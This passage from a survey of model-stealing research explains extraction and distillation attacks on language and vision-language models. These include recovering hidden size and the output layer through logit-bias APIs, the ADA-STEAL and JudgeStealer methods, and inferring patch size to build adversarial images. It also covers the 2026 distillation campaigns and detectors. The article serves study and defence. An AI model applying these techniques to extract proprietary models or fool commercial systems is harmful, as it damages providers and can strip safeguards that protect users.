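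$$\log\frac{S(y^- \mid x)}{S(y^+ \mid x)} + \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\log\frac{S(y^- \mid x)}{S(y_V \mid x)}\right).$$

The first part makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The second part makes the victim's answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the clip function limits this part's influence. If the substitute's preferred answer is too unlikely or its probability has not risen enough, the victim's answer replaces it. Because much of the training uses the substitute's own sentences, the substitute should pick up less of any watermark hidden in the victim's wording.

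Liang and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters to copy commercial models, one of which they describe as having 175 billion. Within a chosen field, the copy matched the victim at turning data into text and scored up to three percentage points lower on translation and question answering. Their theoretical argument that their method needs fewer queries is less convincing, because it compares how many examples each method would need to cover every possible text, and both numbers grow exponentially with the length of the question.

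*JudgeStealer* targets a more specialised skill, grading other models' answers. Developers often use language models as judges to compare systems or to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. A judge can score one answer, choose the better of two, or rank several. *JudgeStealer* requests only scores and infers the comparisons and rankings from them. If three answers score 9, 7 and 4, the attacker also gets three comparisons and a ranking without further queries. These inferred judgements matched the victim's direct ones about 89% of the time.

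The attacker chooses answers that differ in meaning, leave the substitute uncertain, or might trigger a bias in the judge. This selection changes as the substitute learns. Training penalizes the substitute less for scores closer to the victim's. Later training on comparisons and rankings also includes the earlier scores so that the substitute does not forget them. The victims included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best copies reached 73.3% accuracy on scores, 87.0% on comparisons and 71.6% on rankings, with budgets of about 300 to 2,000 queries.

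### Finding the size of the hidden vector

None of these attacks recovers a weight of the victim. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered a whole layer by using the last step of a language model's computation. The model first turns a prompt into a hidden vector $h$ and then multiplies it by a large matrix $W$ to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary:

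$$z = Wh.$$

The matrix $W$ has $v$ rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and $d$ columns, one for each number in the hidden vector. Usually $v$ is much larger than $d$. In LLaMA 7B, $v$ is 32,000 and $d$ is 4,096.

Consider a model with four words and a hidden size of two. Three prompts give the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1):

| Word | Row of $W$ | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
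|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| fox | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| hen | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The fox logit always equals cat plus dog, and the hen logit always equals twice cat minus dog. Every four-dimensional logit vector therefore lies in one plane, and two of them are enough to construct any other. For example, prompt 3's logits are prompt 2's minus prompt 1's. An attacker who sees only the logits can notice this and conclude that the hidden size is two.

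For a real model, the attacker sends more than $d$ random prompts and puts the logit vectors side by side in a matrix $Q$. If $H$ holds the hidden vectors in the same way, then

$$Q = WH.$$

The rank of $Q$, its number of linearly independent columns, cannot exceed $d$. It rises with each new prompt until it reaches $d$. Rounding errors obscure this limit, so the attacker computes the singular values of $Q$, which measure how far the columns spread in each independent direction, and estimates $d$ as the number of values before a sudden drop. On five of six open models, the estimate was within one of the true value. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where the attack found 757 instead of 768 because the model hardly uses the other 11 directions.

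The same calculation gives the attacker a matrix $\tilde W = WG$, where $G$ is an unknown $d \times d$ matrix. In the example, the logits for prompts 1 and 2 already form such a matrix, with

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The recovered matrix's columns define the same plane as those of the true $W$, but its entries differ. Because $Wh = (WG)(G^{-1}h)$ for any invertible matrix $G$, a model with the layer $WG$ and hidden vectors $G^{-1}h$ would return the same logits. Carlini and colleagues prove that no attack on a typical transformer, the usual design for language models, can recover $W$ exactly from its outputs. An attacker could in principle reduce the uncertainty to a rotation or reflection, but has no efficient way to do this.

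### Five OpenAI models

No commercial API they knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to block a word. The attacker adds a large bias $B$ to four tokens, which pushes them into the top five beside the usual favourite, $R$. If $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the returned log-probabilities of token $i$ and the favourite, then

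$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B.$$

Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from every logit, so that amount cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another. If token $i$ has a log-probability of −0.2 after a bias of 10 is added to its logit, and the favourite has −5.0, then token $i$'s original logit is 5.2 below the favourite's.

Each such query reveals four logits, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries for a single prompt. Finding only the hidden size $d$ takes far fewer queries, because the attacker needs the logits of slightly more than $d$ tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues reduced the number further by using the bias to make the model repeat one token and reading logits at every repetition.

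They attacked five models with OpenAI's permission:

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five sizes and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers extracted the full layer for ada and babbage. After they aligned it with the true layer using the best $G$, the typical error per weight was at most 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for a random matrix in their tests on open models. They deleted the extracted data afterwards.

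OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, who discovered the same weakness independently, indicate in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) that OpenAI relied on making the attack expensive by limiting access to log-probabilities. An attacker can work without log-probabilities by adjusting the biases until one token becomes more likely than another, but Carlini and colleagues found the attack about ten times cheaper with both log-probabilities and biases. Removing the bias option would block every version of the attack that either group knew, but customers use it to control what a model writes.

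### What the output space reveals

Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs from a February 2024 version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values of these outputs dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the model's true width was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would make the number look larger. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so they inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo used a similar number for each token. The total could be much larger if the model activates only some of its parameters at a time. Claims that a small copy matches a giant commercial model deserve caution, because the victim's size is often uncertain.

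Knowing the output space also lets an attacker extract further outputs with fewer queries. Once the attacker has $d$ independent outputs, the probabilities of about $d$ tokens determine the rest. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this reduces the number of queries needed for a full set of probabilities from 25,000 to about 800. An attacker could use these probabilities to train a substitute model.

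Customers could use the same technique to check on a provider. Two models almost never share an output space, and even successive training checkpoints of one small model had different ones. If the space stays the same but the answers change, the provider may have altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. A match with a public model could reveal that a company is selling that model in breach of its licence.

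### Low rank beyond the next token

The limit on single-token logits follows from the shape of $W$. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) reports a similar pattern over longer stretches of text, which the shape of $W$ does not explain. The paper builds matrices with a row for each prompt and columns for the logits after many possible continuations. Matrices of much lower rank approximated these well across a wide range of open models.

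This means that a model's behaviour on one prompt is roughly a weighted sum of its behaviour on others. Golowich and colleagues used such sums to generate a coherent reply to a prompt while querying the model only with unrelated or even nonsensical prompts. This is like calculating prompt 3's logits from those of prompts 1 and 2 in the example, but the result is approximate.

In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Liu and Moitra (2024) prove that an attacker can efficiently copy a model whose table of probabilities, rather than logits, has low rank. Such models include hidden Markov models, an older type of language model that moves between a limited number of internal states. The attacker supplies the beginning of a text and receives a random continuation. The number of queries and the computing time grow only polynomially with the rank, vocabulary size, text length and required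 precision. A naive copy would accumulate errors at every token, so their method corrects its estimates at each step.

Modern language models better fit the version in which the attacker receives logits. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) prove that such an attacker can efficiently learn any model whose logit table is close enough to low rank. They tried a simplified version on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The copy produced readable but clumsy sentences, such as "there was a big house, where a family lived in the house".

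The proof does not yet cover real models, because it requires the approximation error to fall quickly as the rank $d$ increases, in proportion to $1/d^{C}$ for a large constant $C$. On a model with about a billion parameters, Golowich and colleagues found that the error fell only in proportion to about $1/d^{0.1}$. At that rate, halving the error requires multiplying the rank by 1,024.

### Why the full weights remain out of reach

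An attacker can train a working imitation of a language model using only text from the victim model. The imitation can replace a paid service on some tasks, but its weights come from the attacker's own base model and training.

Solving for the output layer gives information about the victim's parameters but not a usable model, because the layer only turns hidden vectors into logits, and computing the hidden vectors requires all the earlier layers. In LLaMA 7B, $W$ has $32{,}000 \times 4{,}096$ weights, or about 131 million, which is less than 2% of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer. A competitor mainly learns the hidden size, which roughly indicates the model's overall size.

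They saw no obvious way to continue to the next layer, because the earlier layers are not linear. The attacks that recover small ReLU networks layer by layer don't work on commercial language models either, because they need tiny changes to the input, sharp bends and very precise outputs, none of which these models offer. Transformers also contain components that those methods can't handle, such as attention, which combines information from different positions in the text. And a model with 7 billion weights is tens of thousands of times larger than any network in the 2020 attack.

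## 2025 onward: vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a written prompt, and most answer in text. *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard design, in which a small network called a connector joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder divides the image into square patches and computes a list of numbers for each. The connector converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches and the prompt as one sequence and writes its answer token by token.

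Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ShareGPT4V*, built a typical vision-language model. Its encoder comes from CLIP and cuts a 336 × 336 pixel picture into 14 × 14 pixel patches, so each picture becomes 24 × 24 = 576 tokens. Its language model is a version of Vicuna, one of the imitations of ChatGPT. Both parts are public, so an attacker could start from the same ones, as with BERT. A few models, such as Gemma 4 and Fuyu, have no separate encoder, according to *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026).

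### Why they are harder to copy than classifiers

Orekondy and colleagues copied an eye-disease classifier that returned probabilities for all five grades, even for an everyday photograph. A model that writes medical reports usually returns only words, and only a small part of its large vocabulary is medically relevant. The substitute can't learn from the victim when to write "enlarged heart" if the victim never writes it in reply to the attacker's pictures. Attacks on medical classifiers avoid this problem and can work very well. In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025), a stolen classifier reached 77% accuracy, compared with 70% for radiologists.

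The model's answer also depends on the prompt. Given the same X-ray, it may identify the angle of the picture, check for a disease or write a full report. An attacker who wants to copy all of these abilities has to cover combinations of pictures and prompts, and pairing 1,000 pictures with 20 prompts takes 20,000 queries.

Querying the victim with images from outside its field causes a further problem. Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) found in *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment* that a model trained to describe chest X-rays responds to everyday photographs with simple, repetitive reports that seldom mention a disease. A substitute trained on these reports learns the format and the usual phrases but gets few examples of abnormalities.

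### How ADA-STEAL works

Shen and colleagues designed their attack, ADA-STEAL, to get more varied reports out of such a model. Their victim was CheXagent, which writes reports on chest X-rays. The attacker has 500 everyday photographs from CIFAR-100 and no medical data. The attack repeats four steps:

1. The attacker sends the photographs to the victim, always with the same request for a radiologist's findings, and trains the substitute on the reports that come back.
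2. The attacker asks a public language model, Zephyr-7B, for normal and abnormal descriptions of the parts of a chest X-ray, such as the heart and diaphragm, and combines them into new reports. Zephyr never receives a picture.
3. The attacker alters each photograph to make the substitute more likely to produce one of the new reports.
4. The attacker sends the altered photographs to the victim and trains the substitute on the victim's answers.

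Three rounds of 500 pictures use 1,500 queries. The attacker trains the substitute's weights with the same loss as the imitators of ChatGPT, but with a photograph $x$ and the fixed prompt $t$ as input:

$$\ell(x, y) = -\sum_j \log S(y_j \mid x, t, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}),$$

where $y$ is the victim's report. To alter a photograph, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels instead. With $\bar y$ as the new report, the published formula for the change is

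$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(x, \bar y)\big),$$

and the victim receives $x + \delta$. The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ gives the direction in which each pixel raises the loss, so adding $\delta$ should make the report $\bar y$ less likely. The attack's stated objective is to make it more likely, which requires subtracting $\delta$. The formula probably contains a sign error, but if the experiments followed it literally, the attack pushed the photographs away from the new reports.

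When composing $\bar y$, the attacker uses an abnormal description with 80% probability, a normal one with 10%, and the original with 10%. In one example, an altered photograph of a mushroom led CheXagent to report an enlarged heart and low lung volumes. The diagnosis is absurd, but the substitute can learn from it how the victim describes those conditions. Zephyr's mistakes do limited damage because its reports only guide the alterations, and the substitute trains on the victim's reports.

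Most of ADA-STEAL's method comes from earlier attacks. Knockoff Nets trained substitutes on the victim's answers to unrelated photographs. Papernot and colleagues made new queries using the sign of the substitute's gradient for the label the victim had given. Sanyal and colleagues used the substitute's gradients because they had no access to the victim's. ADA-STEAL adds another language model, which suggests answers that the victim has not yet given.

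### How good the copied reports were

Shen and colleagues tested the copies on two collections of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports, MIMIC-CXR and the smaller IU X-ray. The RadGraph score extracts the medical findings and the relations between them from a report and compares them with those in the radiologist's report. ROUGE-L measures shared wording. The attacker started either from IDEFICS, a general vision-language model, or from a version of CheXagent whose medically trained language model the researchers had replaced with the general-purpose Mistral-7B:

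| Model | RadGraph, MIMIC-CXR | ROUGE-L, MIMIC-CXR | RadGraph, IU X-ray | ROUGE-L, IU X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent, the victim | 20.7 | 26.5 | 26.1 | 32.2 |
| IDEFICS before the attack | 0.7 | 14.6 | 0.3 | 14.1 |
| IDEFICS, Knockoff Nets method | 12.5 | 20.2 | 14.0 | 22.9 |
| IDEFICS, ADA-STEAL | 15.6 | 23.2 | 19.4 | 29.8 |
| Modified CheXagent before the attack | 0.6 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
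| Modified CheXagent, Knockoff Nets method | 16.3 | 23.2 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
| Modified CheXagent, ADA-STEAL | 18.7 | 24.7 | 25.8 | 26.6 |

ADA-STEAL beat the simpler method in every comparison, but the simpler method accounts for most of the improvement. On MIMIC-CXR, the simpler method raised IDEFICS's RadGraph score by 11.8 points, and ADA-STEAL added 3.1 more. The victim's repetitive reports were enough for the copy to reach 60% of the victim's score, perhaps because many real reports use the same stock phrases.

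The starting model mattered at least as much as the altered photographs. The simpler method scored higher on RadGraph with the modified CheXagent than ADA-STEAL did with IDEFICS. Shen and colleagues describe replacing only CheXagent's language model, so the modified version apparently kept the victim's image encoder, which was already trained on X-rays. A real attacker could hardly have that starting model, so the IDEFICS results are a better guide to what an outsider could do.

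The scores compare the copies' reports with radiologists' reports, so they measure task accuracy, not fidelity to the victim. The victim's own scores were also low. In another test, the victim was Med-Flamingo, which scored only 2.7 on RadGraph. The copy beat Med-Flamingo on ROUGE-L, 17.2 to 12.8, but the copy's starting model, IDEFICS, had already scored 14.6 before learning from Med-Flamingo.

### What the attacker's pictures contributed

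Even without Zephyr's reports, Shen and colleagues' attack produced a better copy than Knockoff Nets. Adding the reports improved the copy, and using GPT-4 in place of Zephyr improved it further. Changing the pixels too little left the victim's answers much the same, while changing them too much made the copy worse. Values of $\varepsilon$ between 0.05 and 0.2 generally worked well. The main experiments used 0.2, although 0.05 gave a higher RadGraph score on IU X-ray (22.3 versus 19.4).

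They then varied the pictures, using IDEFICS and $\varepsilon = 0.05$:

| Attacker's first pictures | RadGraph, MIMIC-CXR | RadGraph, IU X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 14.1 | 22.3 |
| 10% real X-rays | 15.5 | 21.1 |
| 50% real X-rays | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| Only real X-rays | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| Random noise | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The researchers intended the attack with real X-rays from the victim's training data as an upper bound, but it did much worse than the attack with photographs. They suggest that the alterations made the X-rays look less like real ones. If so, the comparison shows that altering good queries is harmful, but it provides little evidence of how well an attacker with X-rays could do, because such an attacker could send them unaltered.

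Shen and colleagues call the attack data-free because it uses no medical data. It still uses real photographs, and its failure with noise suggests that they matter. The attack is therefore closer to Knockoff Nets than to attacks that train a generator without any real data.

The experiments covered one task with one fixed prompt, and the victims were open models that the researchers ran themselves. CheXagent always gave the same answer to the same picture, which commercial models often do not. The reason for avoiding medical data was also partly artificial, because someone who wanted a similar model could train on MIMIC-CXR, a public database with about 369,000 training X-rays and their reports. The attack would be more useful against a hospital's model for a type of scan with no public dataset, but Shen and colleagues did not test one.

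They did not test defences either. Many existing defences alter the probabilities that a classifier returns, but this victim returns only text, and altering that text could mislead a doctor. *When Background Matters* (2026), which attacks medical vision-language models with misleading images, still cites ADA-STEAL as its example of model stealing in this field.

### Finding the patch size by counting squares

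Other researchers have recovered details of how commercial models process pictures. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) showed models a grid of coloured squares and asked how many squares it had along each side. People find this easy, but the models' accuracy fell sharply when the squares were certain sizes.

Suppose the encoder's patches are 14 pixels wide. If each coloured square is 28 pixels wide, it contains exactly four patches, each a single colour. If each square is 30 pixels wide, the first boundary falls two pixels inside the third patch, so that patch contains an edge. The models count much less reliably without edges inside patches, even though neighbouring patches still differ in colour where squares meet, so accuracy drops whenever the width of the squares is a multiple of the patch size.

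Hu and colleagues used grids of six by six squares and varied the width:

| Model | Widths at which accuracy dropped | Inferred patch size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 48, 64, 80 | 16 |
| Claude 3.7 | 28, 42, 56, 70, 84 | 14 |
| Claude 4.5 | 28, 42, 56, 70, 84 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 32, 48, 64, 80 | 16 |

Qwen's configuration is public, so anyone can check that result. For the private models, the evidence is the regular spacing of the drops. Hu and colleagues statistically compared spacings from 8 to 27 pixels for Claude 3.7 and found that 14 pixels fitted best.

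GPT-4o showed no regular pattern, which suggested that it resizes every picture to a fixed width $S$ before cutting it into patches. To recover the pattern, the attacker places the grid in the top-left corner of a black canvas of width $L$. Resizing now multiplies the width of every square by $S/L$, however large the grid is. If the patch size is $P$, the drops should therefore come at multiples of

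$$T = \frac{PL}{S}.$$

On a canvas 448 pixels wide, the drops were 14 pixels apart, so $S/P = 448/14 = 32$. If this ratio is constant, the drops should be 15, 16 and 17 pixels apart on canvases of 480, 512 and 544 pixels, and the researchers found those spacings.

Several combinations of width and patch size still fit the ratio, such as a width of 448 pixels with patches of 14, or 512 with patches of 16. To choose between them, the attacker resizes each test picture to a candidate width before sending it. If the candidate is right, the model doesn't need to resize the picture further, and its answer should usually match its answer for the original. When Hu and colleagues compared 512 with 448, only the 512 version matched in 320 cases and only the 448 version in 109. The 512 version also matched clearly more often than 480 and 544, so they concluded that GPT-4o uses patches of 16 pixels.

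The full experiment took about 48,000 queries per model, but the pattern was visible with 8,000 (200 pictures for each of about 40 widths), which cost $10 to $50. The method assumes that the service doesn't crop the picture or resize it in unpredictable ways. Random resizing would therefore be a defence, as would an encoder that uses convolutional layers to divide the picture.

This attack continues the work on recovering architecture and training settings. Like the hidden size that Carlini and colleagues found for OpenAI's models, the patch size is one number from a private design, and it gives the attacker none of the weights. Its main use is in making adversarial images. Hu and colleagues altered 1,000 pictures by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, using three public encoders as stand-ins for the victim, and counted how often each commercial model gave the wrong answer they had chosen:

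| Design of the altered pictures | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge of how the models resize | 78.5% | 13.5% |
| To fool GPT-4o and spare Claude | 86.5% | 4.5% |
| To fool Claude and spare GPT-4o | 62.5% | 18.5% |

Knowing how the models process pictures helped in both directions, but the pictures designed to fool only Claude still fooled GPT-4o more than three times as often as they fooled Claude.

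### Training on commercial models' descriptions

ADA-STEAL's main difficulty largely disappears when the victim is a general-purpose model, because ordinary photographs are within that model's field and it describes them in detail. Developers of open vision-language models have trained their models on such descriptions since at least 2023. They use the same technique as functional extraction, but they publish what they do and care more about building a good model than copying a particular one.

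Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 Vision describe about 100,000 pictures. They wrote separate prompts for different kinds of picture, asking, for example, for the names of landmarks or the text on signs. The descriptions averaged 942 characters, compared with 52 for the human captions in a widely used dataset. They then trained their own captioning model on GPT-4 Vision's descriptions and used it to describe 1.2 million more pictures. A developer who does this pays for 100,000 answers and gets more than ten times as many training examples.

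Ten volunteers compared the two models' descriptions of 100 pictures. They preferred GPT-4 Vision's in 38.2% of cases and the new model's in 35.3%, and found the rest about equally good. As with the copies of ChatGPT, such preferences may partly reflect style, but training on the new model's descriptions also improved benchmark results. Chen and colleagues trained the same model on the same 558,000 pictures with two sets of captions. Its score on MMBench, a test of visual perception and reasoning, rose from 65.3 to 66.2 with short captions from an older public model, and to 68.3 with captions from the model that had learned from GPT-4 Vision.

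Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026), in *RubiCap*, warn that a model trained directly on another's captions may copy the narrative style without improving its visual understanding. Their method instead uses stronger models to critique the model being trained, called the student. Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, describe a picture, and Gemini compares their descriptions with the student's. Gemini then writes pass-or-fail criteria for what the student missed, such as reading the words on a cake. The student writes several captions, a separate language model checks them against the criteria, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely.

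GPT-4.1 rated captions from students trained this way above those from students trained directly on captions by people, GPT-4 Vision or a much larger Qwen model. A student with 3 billion parameters also produced better training data for new vision-language models than GPT-4 Vision did. The student still learned from commercial models, but from their criticism rather than their sentences, much as LoRD makes a text model rely less on the victim's exact words.

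Deitke and colleagues call models trained on data like ShareGPT4V's "effectively distillations of proprietary VLMs". They wanted to build a strong open model without such data, so they paid people to describe 712,000 pictures aloud, for 60 to 90 seconds each. People gave more detail when speaking than when typing, and the recordings proved that the descriptions had not come from a model. Their largest model came second only to GPT-4o in a comparison by human raters, so it was possible to build a competitive model in 2024 without copying.

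Distillation from proprietary models remained common, however. Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Molmo2* that the strongest open-weight models either learn from proprietary ones or keep their training data secret. They say they built their own video datasets without distilling proprietary models, but for one dataset, annotators started from answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written from text captions, without seeing the videos. Claude's wording could therefore reach the new model through any answers the annotators accepted.

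Commercial providers object when competitors collect such data on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists computer vision among the abilities that the Chinese company Moonshot tried to extract from Claude.

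## 2025 and 2026: mass distillation of commercial models and the defences against it

In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said that Chinese companies were harvesting their models' capabilities in coordinated campaigns, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Google cited an attack that sent Gemini 100,000 queries. Anthropic reported millions of queries to Claude, far more than researchers had ever sent to a commercial language model.

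The companies call this distillation, a technique that developers routinely use legitimately. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee that distillation is now commonly used to create synthetic training data. A strong model writes examples and another model trains on the text, without the probabilities that Hinton and colleagues used in 2015. Academics also distil commercial models, and Toner said that people largely accept this as long as the academics aren't building a commercial competitor. The dispute is therefore mostly about permission. Fortune (2026) describes it as part of a long debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

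### The allegations

In its February post, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the labs bought access from resellers that spread requests over many accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

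MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, mostly about writing code and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot accounted for over 3.4 million exchanges, which covered a wider range of skills. DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000, less than 1% of the total. In some of its exchanges, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, and such grades can supply the reward in reinforcement learning. In others, it asked for versions of politically sensitive answers that would pass censorship.

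Anthropic says the labs wanted either answers to train on or tens of thousands of new tasks for reinforcement learning. In the second case, Claude supplies only the tasks, and the model being trained generates its own solutions.

Anthropic attributed the campaigns with "high confidence", using IP addresses, details of the requests, and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It also matched the timing of MiniMax's campaign to the company's public product plans. The post describes this evidence but doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

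Anthropic (2026) gave much larger figures in a September report on misuse of its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* counts seven accused labs, including Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. 93.5 The Lloyd, a radio station, carried a news report on the largest campaign, which Anthropic linked to Alibaba. Anthropic had already accused Alibaba earlier in the year:

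| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, earlier claim | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | over 25,000 |
| Alibaba, September report | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | not given |
| Moonshot | ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures can't be added. On the peak day, Alibaba's accounts averaged about 850 exchanges each. Moonshot's averaged fewer than six a day, which looks like ordinary use.

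According to Anthropic, Moonshot's chatbot Kimi silently forwarded customers' questions to Claude and displayed the answers as its own. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek then trained on such answers. If so, the labs got a surrogate dataset of their customers' own questions with no extra effort. Some of the conversations contained customers' sensitive information. The forwarding also makes the totals harder to interpret, because some answers shown to customers may never have been used for training.

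### The US government's accusations and China's reply

In an April memo, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. He warned that this lets them release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He also promised to share information about attacks and help companies coordinate. Writers in Lawfare welcomed the quick response but were "underwhelmed" by these measures. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

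In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). They say the companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. The list includes Claude 3.7, which came out after R1, as well as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but they don't say so. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and use.

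### How much of the labs' progress comes from distillation

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of obtaining the distilled data. Anthropic makes the weaker claim that the labs' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic, which competes with these labs and supports export controls on chips, uses this claim to argue that the labs' progress is not evidence against those controls.

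The number of exchanges alone can't show how much they helped. If an average exchange contained 500 tokens, the 16 million exchanges in the February post would hold 8 billion tokens, about 50 times as much as the largest dataset in Gudibande and colleagues' imitation experiments. But a small, well-chosen set can matter too. In the same experiments, 6,000 questions and answers closed most of the gap to ChatGPT on a factual test. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could therefore have been useful, although they alone can hardly have been the core of its work.

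A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data, as Chen and colleagues did with picture captions. Only the accused labs could run that test on their own models. Anthropic says distilling at this scale requires advanced chips, so even by its account the labs did a lot of training of their own.

The companies also object to distillation on safety grounds. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that labs have released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities, and that Zhipu copied American models' cybersecurity skills. Jahan and Sun's medical copy lost the victim model's safeguards, but Gudibande and colleagues' copies kept some, so whether safeguards survive probably depends on which answers the developer collects.

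### Six attacks with a thousand queries

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues released MEA-Bench, which compares attacks on language models and defences against them under the same conditions. In the attack comparison, the victim was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and the substitute started from a Llama model with 8 billion. Both could already follow instructions. The victim returned only text, and each attack was allowed 1,000 queries.

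Most attacks drew their queries from a pool in which 80% were instructions that people had typed into chatbots and 20% were questions about subjects such as mathematics and science. The simplest attack, SeqKD, trains the substitute on the victim's answers. SODA starts with the substitute trained by SeqKD and then trains it to prefer the victim's answers to its own. GAD adds a discriminator, as in a GAN, to tell the two models' answers apart. QEDKS uses templates to expand three starting questions into 498 more, then asks 499 follow-up questions based on the answers.

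Accuracy is the average over six tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. Similarity compares the meaning of the substitute's and victim's answers to the same prompts, on a scale where unrelated text scores about 0 and identical text scores 1. Repetition is the share of four-word sequences in an answer that repeat earlier ones:

| Attack | Accuracy | Similarity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
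| SODA | 61.1% | 0.338 | 12% |
| Plain imitation | 61.1% | 0.337 | 12% |
| Model Leeching | 61.1% | 0.073 | 6% |
| QEDKS | 59.1% | 0.349 | 12% |
| LoRD | 57.4% | 0.289 | 19% |
| GAD | 55.8% | 0.148 | 56% |

The more elaborate methods, LoRD and GAD, did worse than plain imitation on average, though GAD was the best of the six on school mathematics. Model Leeching had the lowest similarity, probably because it trains only on the victim's final answers.

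These scores are weak evidence of how much ability the attacks transferred. Liu and colleagues don't give the substitute's score before the attack, and plain imitation scored about the same with 100 queries (60.7%), 1,000 (61.1%) and 10,000 (60.5%). Most of the substitute's accuracy probably came from its earlier training. With 10,000 queries, the substitute also became more repetitive, and its similarity to the victim fell to 0.139.

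MEA-Bench's query budgets are tiny compared with those of the reported campaigns. DeepSeek's alleged total in February was 150 times the standard budget of 1,000 queries, MiniMax's was 13,000 times, and Alibaba's was 151,000 times. The campaigns also targeted coding and tool use, which MEA-Bench doesn't test.

### Spotting the queries

A single query from a distillation campaign can look harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic looks for repetitive prompts on a few valuable skills and for signs that accounts are linked. DeepSeek's accounts, for instance, shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. The US agencies advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their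 usage limits, and to compare records with other providers, since a campaign may send only part of its traffic to each one.

MEA-Bench tests three detectors that see only the text of the queries, in batches of 50. One of them, MMD, turns each query into an embedding and measures how far a batch $A$ lies from ordinary traffic $B$:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(a,a')} + \overline{k(b,b')} - 2\,\overline{k(a,b)}.$$

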